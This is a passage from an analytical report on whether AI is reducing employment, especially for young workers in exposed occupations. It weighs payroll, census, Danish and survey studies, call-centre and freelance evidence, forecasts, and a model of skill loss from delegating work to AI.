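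The within-firm estimate for the most exposed fifth of occupations has weakened. In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match jobs to exposure scores and filled in missing occupation codes. When they applied their original sample rules to the new data, the estimated decline was less than half as large as in August 2025 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The estimated decline for the next most exposed fifth held up, at about 12%. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, they acknowledge that this sensitivity "raises legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

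Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) have also made their wording more cautious. Their first version described early evidence consistent with an AI revolution beginning to have a significant effect on entry-level workers. They now call their findings descriptive indicators and say explicitly that they are not causal estimates.

### Interest rates and bad timing

Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, think the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases are a more likely cause of the job losses than AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022 to fight inflation. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April of that year and fell steeply over the following months, well before ChatGPT was released. Those occupations are concentrated in sectors such as information and finance, which the two economists argue are especially sensitive to borrowing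 costs.

They also doubt that firms could have replaced people so quickly. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Companies could not build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March of that year, and the business version of ChatGPT came out only in August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large US firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

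Simple arithmetic may explain the effect on young workers. In an occupation with equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65, suppose nobody is hired or dismissed for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. The older groups lose some people to ageing but gain as many from the group below. A hiring freeze that has nothing to do with age can therefore look like discrimination against the young. Consistent with this explanation, advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

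Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the jobs most exposed to AI are, if anything, less exposed to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but little on language models. When they adjust for interest-rate exposure, the gap for young workers hardly changes. But their measure comes from before 2020, mainly reflects industries that produce goods, and does not distinguish between age groups, so it might miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software firms.

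They partly agreed with their critics about timing. With the within-firm method, the decline became noticeable only in 2024, and they accepted that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier drop. The later start makes the AI explanation more plausible, because by 2024 the tools were much better and firms had had time to adopt them. But the 19% figure covers every change since November 2022, so it probably includes losses that AI did not cause.

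Interest rates explain later developments less well, because they stabilised and then fell while the gap kept widening. The ageing argument also weakens with time. If firms had simply hired too few people in 2023, many of those missing recruits would now be in their late twenties, and the gap in the youngest group should have started to close. Instead, firms have continued to hire relatively few young people for exposed jobs, and Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the pattern, whatever its cause, is "not going away."

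Critics have also attributed the gap to overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic. That doesn't seem to fully explain it, because the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or all computer occupations.

### Remote work and education

Many jobs exposed to AI are easy to do from home, and remote work may hurt beginners, perhaps because they learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring becomes much weaker once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied almost the same method to the ADP data and found instead that the link with AI persisted and the link with remote work weakened.

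Nobody has fully explained this disagreement. The two teams use different data and define "junior" differently, one by type of role and the other by age. The ADP result gets some support from jobs people can't do from home, because even among these, young people's employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations, such as bank teller. On the other side, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found some link between graduate unemployment in summer 2026 and remote work, but no significant rise in that unemployment overall.

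Education is the most serious problem for the study. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the sample of firms observed since 2018 because it covers the period before the pandemic.

| Adjusted for | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
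| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Interest-rate exposure | −17.8 points | −17.4 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −18.5 points |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points | −5.9 points |
| All three | −8.0 points | −5.1 points |

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimate by about half in the preferred sample and by more than two thirds in the other. The remaining estimate in the preferred sample, 9.1 points, is statistically significant only by a lenient test, with a 95% interval from about zero to 20 points. The other three estimates in the last two rows are not significant even by that test.

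It's not clear whether this adjustment for education is right. If young graduates are doing badly for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, researchers should remove that effect. But AI is especially good at the kind of work graduates do, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

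The data can't easily separate the effects of exposure and education, because the two are so closely linked. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. Among occupations with mostly graduates, young people's employment fell overall, but only slightly more in the more exposed occupations, which suggests that something besides exposure contributed. Among occupations with few graduates, however, employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed. Poor schooling for graduates can't explain this difference, which extends to workers up to age 30.

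### A decline that began before ChatGPT

In this study, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was also falling relative to the least exposed before November 2022. Early in the pandemic, it had held up much better, and by mid-2020 the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed compared with 2018 and 2019. By November 2022 they had lost roughly all of that gain, and they have since fallen about 17 points below their old position.

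Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline had only been a return to normal after the pandemic, it would have stopped when the groups returned to their pre-pandemic position. This is a good argument against the idea that the gap just reflects the end of a boom.

The job losses could be part of a longer decline with another cause. By a rough calculation, the exposed occupations lost about 0.45 points a month between mid-2020 and November 2022, and about 0.40 points a month afterwards, so on average the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT came out. The earlier losses may have been a correction, and AI may have caused the later ones at a similar pace by coincidence, but the trend alone gives no reason to think so.

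### Smaller gaps in national surveys

ADP's payroll data overrepresent large firms and highly exposed occupations relative to the US economy. The main sample also excludes firms that opened or closed during the period, although including them makes little difference to the results. If young people who fail to get a job at the sampled firms find similar work at start-ups that use another payroll service, the study will overstate job losses.

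Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 points in the survey, where the estimate is also consistent with zero.

The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 points in the ADP payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the payroll data show a gap of 7 points but the survey shows the most exposed occupations growing about 25 points faster than the least exposed. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey's responses. Without the weights, the overall gap in the survey is about 5 points.

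The 19% figure should therefore not be applied to all young Americans in exposed jobs. It probably describes offices in finance, technology and professional services better than hospitals or schools.

Other evidence is mixed. A Brookings review contrasts the ADP study with research by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, who found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less for workers in more exposed occupations. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey much smaller than ADP's records. Researchers in Denmark, cited by Iscenko and Curto Millet, also found a decline in early-career employment, but found that AI adoption had not caused it.

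### Census records show fewer hires

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, avoids relying on one payroll company by using government records that match employees to employers. It compares more and less exposed industries in each state. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12%, after statistical adjustments, over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It stayed stable in less exposed industries.

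This supports the ADP study, because the decline came mainly from fewer hires and appeared in most sectors of the economy, not only in technology. Tucker found that the rate of hiring had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate can recover while the number of hires stays lower, because it is measured against a smaller workforce. If an industry used to employ 100 young people and hire 40 a year, and now employs 88 and hires 35, the rate is still about 40%, although five fewer people get a job each year.

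Tucker's records identify industries but not occupations, so they can't distinguish an insurance company's programmers from its cleaners. Some evidence also suggests that hiring and employment had started to shift around the beginning of the pandemic. Tucker estimates that interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment by mid-2025, but finds no evidence that they explain the sudden fall in hires.

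That sudden fall is hard to interpret. Hiring of young people dropped relative to that of older workers in the same industries just when ChatGPT came out, and a slow trend such as remote work would not produce such an abrupt change. But the drop also came before most firms could have put the technology to use. Employers might have held back on hiring because they expected AI to take over the work, or something else may have happened at about the same time. The ADP study's within-firm estimates avoid this difficulty because they show a decline only from 2024, so the two studies' results match more closely in direction than in timing.

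### Longer searches for work

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, November 2026) reports that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. Workers in these occupations are not leaving or losing their jobs any faster than others, but they are taking longer to find new ones. This would be expected if employers were hiring fewer people for exposed jobs.

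Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) also report, in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, that unemployed people's chances of finding work fell more in occupations highly exposed to AI. But in a companion article, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they estimate that less exposed workers account for about half of the overall decline in job-finding rates since mid-2023. They conclude that AI exposure is an important factor but not the dominant one.

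In January 2026, the Dallas Fed found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen mainly because fewer of them moved straight into a job from outside the workforce, for example from university. Layoffs and low job-finding rates among the unemployed contributed less.

Unemployment figures can miss people who never get a first job in an exposed occupation. The unemployment rate includes only those who are looking for work, as Ozimek and Goldschlag point out in an article for the Economic Innovation Group. The Current Population Survey also assigns unemployed people to their most recent occupation, according to Dominski and Lee. A graduate who has applied for fifty programming jobs and never held one therefore doesn't count as an unemployed programmer, and if she takes a job in a café, she doesn't count as unemployed at all. To detect this kind of displacement, an assessor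 also needs hiring records by age and occupation.

### Better models, wider adoption or neither

The gap in the ADP data grew from 15% to 19% while AI models improved, but wider adoption of AI could also explain the increase. In Texas, for example, the share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 40% to two thirds in the two years to May 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*).

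The gap could have widened for a while without any further change in either. For example, an occupation might employ 1,000 people aged 22 to 25, hire 250 new 22-year-olds every year, and lose nobody before they turn 26. If employers permanently cut hiring to 200 a year, the number of young workers falls to 950 after one year, then 900, 850 and finally 800. The gap grows by five points a year for four years after a single cut. Real workers also join at 23 or 24 and often leave early, so a gap from a single cut would level off sooner. The actual gap was still widening in the fourth year, which is modest evidence that employers have cut back further.

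Some direct evidence links job losses to AI adoption. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped US states by Claude use relative to the size of their workforce. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in the states with the lightest. Differences in AI capability can't explain this pattern, because the same models are available in every state. Other differences between states might explain it. The losses were also largest in the West and the Northeast, which may have more of the kinds of firms that cut back for reasons other than AI.

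Capability may still matter, because firms have little reason to adopt a model that can't do the work. But there is no sign of a sudden effect. The share of problems that AI systems solved in a well-known software engineering test rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, while the gap in employment widened gradually. Firms may need a year or two to act on such a large improvement, which would spread its effect over time.

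Dominski and Lee use exposure scores that change over time, so their study comes closest to testing the effect of AI capability. They compared the six months from October 2022 with the six months from October 2024, and found that employment fell most in occupations where AI's estimated abilities had grown most. Unemployment also rose more in these occupations, and working hours fell.

However, this is only one measurement before and one after, and firms probably adopted AI fastest where it had improved most. The scores are also language models' estimates of what language models can do. The results partly conflict with the ADP study, too. Dominski and Lee found larger effects among men and among workers over 50, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found steeper declines among young women than young men, and no comparable gap among older workers.

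Researchers could separate the effects of more capable models from those of wider adoption by following firms that already used AI heavily before a new model came out. Suppose the new model is much better at bookkeeping but no better at translation. If these firms then hire fewer junior bookkeepers but as many translators as before, the improvement in the model is the likely cause. Researchers would need to know which models each firm uses and when it started using them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't yet get this information for ADP's clients because the firms in their data are anonymous.

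## Measuring job losses across the whole economy

Young workers in exposed occupations can fall well behind their peers without much effect on national employment, because there are few of them. Suppose a country has 100 million jobs, and young people in exposed occupations hold 2 million of them. If a fifth of those 2 million jobs disappear, total employment falls by 0.4%. If half of the people affected find other work, it falls by only 0.2%, which normal employment growth of 1% a year would make up in less than three months.

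Similarly, unemployed Americans' chances of finding work have fallen most for people in exposed occupations who normally have steady work. But Borovičková and Macaluso estimate that this group accounts for at most about a third of the overall decline since July 2023, because it makes up a small share of the unemployed.

Steady total employment can also hide a drop in hiring. A company with 1,000 employees might lose 100 a year and hire 100 replacements. If only 60 leave the next year, the company can hire 60 and stay the same size, but 40 fewer people get a job there. The US labour market looks a bit like this. In September 2026 employers laid off only 1% of their staff, and by early November the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit had fallen to its lowest on record, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. But hiring was stagnant.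 People who have never had a job generally can't claim the benefit, so the claims would not reveal a shortage of first jobs.

The labour economist Guy Berger advises against inferring AI's effect from such totals. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, he notes that software developers' share of US employment rose over the past year, although AI has changed their work more than most.

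### Two Danish studies that disagree

In Denmark, researchers can check whether jobs disappear at the firms that use AI, because official registers record employees' pay and hours every month. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked these registers to a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers came from 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountancy, software development and customer support. About 43% of the workplaces encouraged staff to use chatbots.

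In the two years after ChatGPT came out, total hours worked changed by about the same amount at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use as at those that didn't. The estimate rules out a difference of more than 2%. Early-career employment fell in several of the occupations studied, as it did in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

The study could still have missed a modest effect on beginners. Their share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%. The estimates are consistent with chatbots having lowered that share by up to a third of a point at workplaces that encouraged their use, or about 4% of beginners' jobs there. Since only 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, it would explain at most 0.14 of the 0.6 points, just under a quarter.

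The study could also have missed a larger effect if that effect was similar at all firms. If every employer froze hiring because it expected AI to take over the work, workplaces with and without chatbots would shrink together and the comparison would show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for signs of this and found few. The 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of all hours worked in Denmark, and 99.5% of people who didn't use chatbots said AI had not affected their earnings. But the survey only went to people who had jobs in these occupations in 2024, so it left out people who hadn't been hired.

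Much of the change seems to have happened within existing jobs. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had also taken on new work, such as reviewing AI output or, for teachers, detecting AI-written homework.

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *Prompting Change*, used the same employment register and did find a loss. They compared Danish firms that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that never adopted it. After two years, employment at the adopters was about 8% below its earlier trend relative to the other firms. The loss was concentrated among under-30s and highly educated workers, and came from reduced hiring rather than departures. Average hourly wages did not change.

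This study has an extra year of data and covers other kinds of AI as well as chatbots, so it may have detected an effect that was still too small to see in 2024. It may also overstate the effect. Both groups of firms kept growing, so the 8% is a shortfall against earlier growth, not a fall in headcount. If the adopters had been expanding unusually fast after the pandemic, a return to normal growth would produce a shortfall even if AI had no effect. The two groups show no gap before 2023, but this is less reassuring than usual because subtracting each firm's earlier trend removes most such gaps automatically.

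Bonin and colleagues saw no clear effect on young people's employment in Denmark as a whole. They think the people adopters did not hire found work elsewhere. As in the earlier example of programmers and electricians, that would also inflate the comparison, because each of these people counts as a loss at one firm and a gain at another.

Some studies have found faster job growth at firms that use AI. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, matched spending records with employment data for 21,559 US firms. The firms that spent most on AI increased employment by roughly 10% after adopting it, and entry-level employment by 12%. A European Central Bank analysis, described in Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026), linked AI investment to more hiring at small firms and little change at large ones. But firms that are expanding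 anyway have more money to spend on AI, so these results don't show that AI created the jobs.

### No clear effect in US surveys

The Budget Lab at Yale University regularly checks whether AI is changing the US labour market. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Shifts in the mix of occupations had not clearly tracked the arrival of AI either. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, about an earlier edition, explains that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the mix should shift away from the jobs most at risk.

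Tracking the mix of occupations can miss a lot of job displacement. If exposed occupations provide 20% of all jobs and one in twenty of their workers moves to another occupation, their share drops only to 19%, which could easily go unnoticed among other changes. If employers hire experienced people instead of beginners, the mix doesn't change at all.

Fairlie and Wu looked for an effect of AI on graduates seeking a first job, a group in which it should appear early. They measured unemployment among 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026. Gradu unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in these months than in the rest of the year, so they compared the rate with earlier summers rather than with spring. It did not jump in 2026. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same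 when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one, whom the official rate leaves out.

The household survey behind these figures includes too few recent graduates to detect small changes. If it reached 3,000 of them each summer and 8% were unemployed, a rise of up to about 1.4 percentage points from one summer to the next, or one extra jobless graduate in every 70, could be due to chance. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the previous four years, so if AI had already reduced hiring in some of those years, only a further reduction would stand out. Graduates who return to university because they can't find work aren't counted as unemployed.

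### Jobs that may disappear later, or that nobody created

Economists at Goldman Sachs think most job losses from AI are still to come. In their November 2026 outlook, they expect another year of little hiring and few layoffs before AI has a larger effect. Their colleague Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers during the transition. He argues that automation eliminates few jobs while the economy is healthy and many more when it slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in each of the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterward.

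Managers may well put off cuts until a recession forces them. The writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, lists reasons a manager might keep people whose reports AI could write, such as having someone to share the blame with and not feeling like a bad guy. But a forecast of delayed losses is hard to test while the economy grows. Goldman expects no recession in 2027, so few AI layoffs that year would fit both its view and the view that there will never be many.

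AI may also already be reducing employment by preventing new jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The analysis found that the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

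The fall of 700,000 is a change in the number of jobs, but the figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued for almost seven years. White-collar job growth about two thirds of a percentage point a year below the trend, for whatever reason, would produce the whole gap. The researchers mention two of the rival explanations discussed earlier, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Remote work may also contribute. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the New York Fed found companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for remote jobs.

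Job advertisements give somewhat better evidence that AI is having an effect. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. A general slowdown can't easily explain that difference, though something other than AI may have hit those industries harder.

### What employers and workers report

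Employers' announcements are an unreliable measure of how many jobs have been lost to AI. A company that has lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, calls AI a convenient scapegoat and argues that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. But companies also have reasons not to mention AI, since blaming it for job cuts can anger customers, unions and the remaining staff. Announcements of job cuts also leave out vacancies that companies decide not to fill.

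Businesses told the Federal Reserve about both layoffs and paused hiring, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). A staffing firm said some larger companies had laid off workers to reduce costs, but AI was not a factor. An IT services firm had "paused hiring plans as it considered using AI instead". It had not yet replaced anyone with AI, but people who might have applied there had already lost an opportunity.

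Official-looking counts of AI layoffs have the same weaknesses. According to AllMind's *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors*, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, counted 17,375 cuts explicitly linked to AI in the first nine months of 2025, and 208,227 that employers blamed on economic conditions.

A survey of workers suggests a much larger number of job losses. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,250 US workers in summer 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job due to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or advance in some other way, and roughly 6% said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI. The result surprised Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist.

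Three percent of the roughly 160 million people on US payrolls would be nearly 5 million people. Only about 38 people in the sample said yes, so the true share could be from about 2% to 4%, or 3 to 6 million people. Even 3 million is far more than employers' announcements suggest, although the count of announcements above covers a shorter period.

However, workers often can't know why they lost a job, and some may blame AI because it is in the news. The question also misses people who never got a job because a company used AI instead. The promotions don't offset the losses either, because one person's promotion doesn't help someone else who is out of work.

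### Call centres

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that customer support would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). Call centres are therefore a good place to look for large losses. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts global call centre employment 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the last eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009.

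The loss is larger if it includes jobs that were never created. If call centres would otherwise have grown their staff by 3% each year, their employment is now about 13% lower than it would have been.

The Philippines' outsourcing industry is still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This is consistent with the global figure, because one country can gain jobs while others lose more. The Philippines may be doing better than similar countries, since Revelio Labs describes call centres as a shrinking route into office work in middle- and lower-income countries. The Philippine figure also includes other outsourced work, such as IT services, so it doesn't show whether call centres there are growing.

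AI may also help companies move call centre work abroad. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, says the technology expected to shrink the offshore industry "is fueling its expansion" (Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). The customer-support study described earlier found that an AI assistant helped inexperienced agents most, so AI could make new staff overseas easier to train. An American agent might then lose her job partly because of AI, but global employment would stay the same because someone in Manila would take her calls.

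### Freelance work

Clients can stop using a freelancer without dismissing anyone, so AI may affect freelance work sooner than permanent jobs. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of how companies replace labour with AI, cites research that found demand fell by 20–50% for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation. Demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development was stable or rose. Another study it cites found that freelancers in exposed occupations lost both work and income.

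A large percentage gain in one market may not make up for a smaller percentage loss in another, because the markets differ in size. If a market with 1,000 translation jobs shrinks by 30% and one with 100 machine-learning jobs grows by 50%, 300 jobs disappear and only 50 appear. Many translators would also struggle to become machine-learning programmers, although one of the cited studies found that ChatGPT helped people move into programming tasks.

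These figures suggest that employees who do similar work are at risk, but they are not a forecast of how many will lose their jobs. A company can stop ordering translations immediately, but an employee who translates may also manage clients or write for the website, and the company may still need that work.

### How the forecasts have done

Amodei's May 2025 forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment runs to May 2030, but its fastest version has failed. US unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Nearly 10 million more Americans would have to be unemployed for the rate to reach 10%, the low end of his range. That could happen by 2030, since the rate rose by about five points in under two years around the 2008 financial crisis, but the national figures don't yet show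 a rise toward 10%.

The part about entry-level jobs is harder to check because official statistics don't count them separately. The gap for young workers in exposed occupations is large, but far less than half of their jobs. Amodei has since described another possibility, in which AI automates 90% of a job and everyone does the remaining 10%.

Other warnings have also been premature. Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 could face the highest unemployment in years, but Fairlie and Wu found no jump that summer. They also report that Altman expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Goldman's economists have been more accurate so far. In October 2025 they predicted "jobless growth", and the economy has since grown with little hiring.

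Theoretical models don't narrow the range of forecasts much. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* describes a model, fitted to US data, with three possible outcomes. In one, employment eventually falls by 23%, with half the loss in the first five years. In another, AI develops without limit and the economy keeps growing, with little effect on employment. So more capable AI doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs, even in a model that allows for very large losses.

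### What data through 2027 could show

The evidence so far fits three views. AI may have little effect on total employment, it may already be reducing hiring, or it may eliminate many jobs in the next recession. The table shows what we would expect to see under each view.

| What to watch | Little effect | Hires already missing | Losses in the next recession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young people's hiring in exposed jobs, if hiring recovers elsewhere | Recovers too | Stays low | Recovers at least partly |
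| White-collar employment while the economy grows | Starts growing again | Falls further behind its old trend | Holds up fairly well |
| Layoffs in exposed jobs, if a recession begins | Rise about as much as in past recessions | May rise little, because firms have already cut hiring | Rise much more than in past recessions |

A sharp rise in layoffs in exposed occupations in 2027, without a recession, would count against all three views and make Amodei's forecast more plausible. If unemployment is still close to 4% at the end of 2027, it could reach 10% by May 2030 only by rising for 29 months almost as fast as it did around 2008.

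By combining graduate data from the summers of 2026 and 2027, Fairlie and Wu could also detect a smaller rise in unemployment than they can with one summer's data.

The two Danish teams could resolve part of their disagreement by applying both methods to the same firms through 2027, using the same definition of an adopter. Humlum and Vestergaard's data end in December 2024, so they can't show whether the much more capable models released since then have affected employment. Data through 2027 could, especially if the researchers also recorded which models each firm used and when.

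## Judging whether the three harms make one another worse

If firms hire fewer beginners now, they may have fewer experts in ten years, and so fewer people who can check what AI produces. Those firms would then find it harder to do without AI and might hand it more work, including the tasks that beginners used to learn from. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes a similar chain, which starts when managers see plausible output from a model and conclude that they no longer need the skill behind it.

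A loop like this can level off. Suppose a firm delegates an extra 100 tasks a month, and the resulting loss of expertise leads it, some years later, to delegate another 50, then another 25, and so on. The total approaches 200 extra tasks a month. It would grow without limit only if the later rounds didn't shrink fast enough. An assessor therefore needs to know how strong the links are as well as whether they exist.

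### The evidence for each link

| Link | Best evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms hire fewer juniors because of AI | US payroll and census records | Fall observed, AI's role inferred |
| Fewer people become experts | Economic models of training | Inferred and modelled |
| Fewer people can check AI's work | Wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists more than experienced ones | Inferred from experiments |
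| Firms become more dependent on AI | The Finnish accountants, whose software was not AI | Observed once, without AI |
| Dependent firms delegate even more | Simulations | Only modelled |

Even the first link is disputed, for example by Lambert and Schindler in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), who point to remote work.

The second link is slow. In a hypothetical occupation with 3,000 experts, people train for ten years and then work as experts for 30, so 100 retire and 100 qualify each year. If firms cut their intake of beginners by a fifth, the number of experts doesn't change for ten years. It then falls by 20 a year, so 20 years after the cut there are still 2,800. We can't tell from hiring data up to 2026 whether this will happen. Skill could decline sooner if the beginners firms still hire learn less because they practise with AI.

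Counting junior workers could also miss a decline in the quality of their training. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models beginners who pick up practical knowledge by working beside an expert. If AI takes over routine tasks, the best experts need fewer beginners, and some beginners learn from weaker experts instead. Those beginners later become weaker mentors themselves, even if total entry-level employment never falls. But if AI lets the best experts supervise more projects, and so more beginners, good practice spreads faster. Ide acknowledges that direct evidence is scarce, though press reports suggest that some graduates are joining mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them.

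Junior hiring may also recover. In the model in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026), firms freeze junior hiring when AI makes people more productive, but later return to their old ratio of juniors to seniors, possibly after some swings. If AI makes people learn faster, the ratio may stay lower permanently. That need not mean fewer experts, because each junior becomes an expert sooner.

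The last link could instead reduce dependence, which would make the loop correct itself. A hospital with too few radiologists to catch a model's errors might use the model less, either by choice or because its insurer insists.

### A model in which skill collapses

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes part of the loop with two equations. *H* is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of tasks they delegate. *K* is the AI's capability, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

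change in *H* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

change in *D* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

The first part of the top equation describes learning. People learn only from tasks they do themselves, and they learn slowly if they have little skill to build on or little left to learn. The second part describes forgetting, which speeds up as they delegate more. In the bottom equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate too. The Greek letters set the speeds, except for ε, a small number included so that people with no skill can start learning.

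With the paper's default values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, ε = 0.01), people with a skill of 0.8 improve if they delegate less than about a quarter of their tasks. If they delegate half, their skill falls by about 0.008 per time step. This widens the gap between them and the AI, which leads them to delegate more.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps. When AI capability was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. When capability was 0.85, skill ended at 0.59, and it fell to 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They place the threshold at about 0.85, where skill drops most steeply. They call this the enrichment paradox, after a finding in ecology that a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

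The threshold depends heavily on people's initial skill and delegation. The simulated people began with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks, and their skill and delegation also varied at random. Without the random variation, the equations have two stable outcomes for any AI capability below 1: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. In the paper's supplement, simulated people who start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate almost nothing keep nearly all their skill at every capability below 1. When Park and colleagues varied the other settings, the threshold moved between about 0.82 and 0.92.

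The collapse also depends on the model's assumptions that AI never teaches anyone and that nobody practises a skill in case they need it later. If AI tutoring doubled the speed of learning, people with a skill of 0.8 could delegate about 40% of their tasks, instead of 25%, without losing skill.

### Why it is hard to leave the dependent state

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. In their supplement, they estimate that getting from no skill back to 0.5 takes about 2,000 steps. That estimate seems to be a mistake, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation gives about 90 steps if everyone stops delegating, close to the 78 in the paper's sensitivity analysis. Falling from 0.8 to 0.1 under full delegation takes about 70 steps, so recovery takes roughly as long as the loss.

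People stay dependent in this model mainly because they keep delegating. Someone with a skill of 0.1 has little reason to struggle through a task that an AI with a capability of 0.9 can do well. In some simulations, newcomers also replace 2% of the population at each step and start at the current average skill, so each generation starts with less skill than the last. Giving newcomers a fixed skill of 0.5 slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

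Regular practice helps less than Park and colleagues suggest in their introduction, where they claim that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most human skill. With AI capability at 0.9, this rule raises final skill by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305, but that is still less than two fifths of the 0.8 that people started with. Only the strictest rule they tested, 40% of tasks without AI, leaves people with more than half of full skill (0.528).

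### What the data can and can't support

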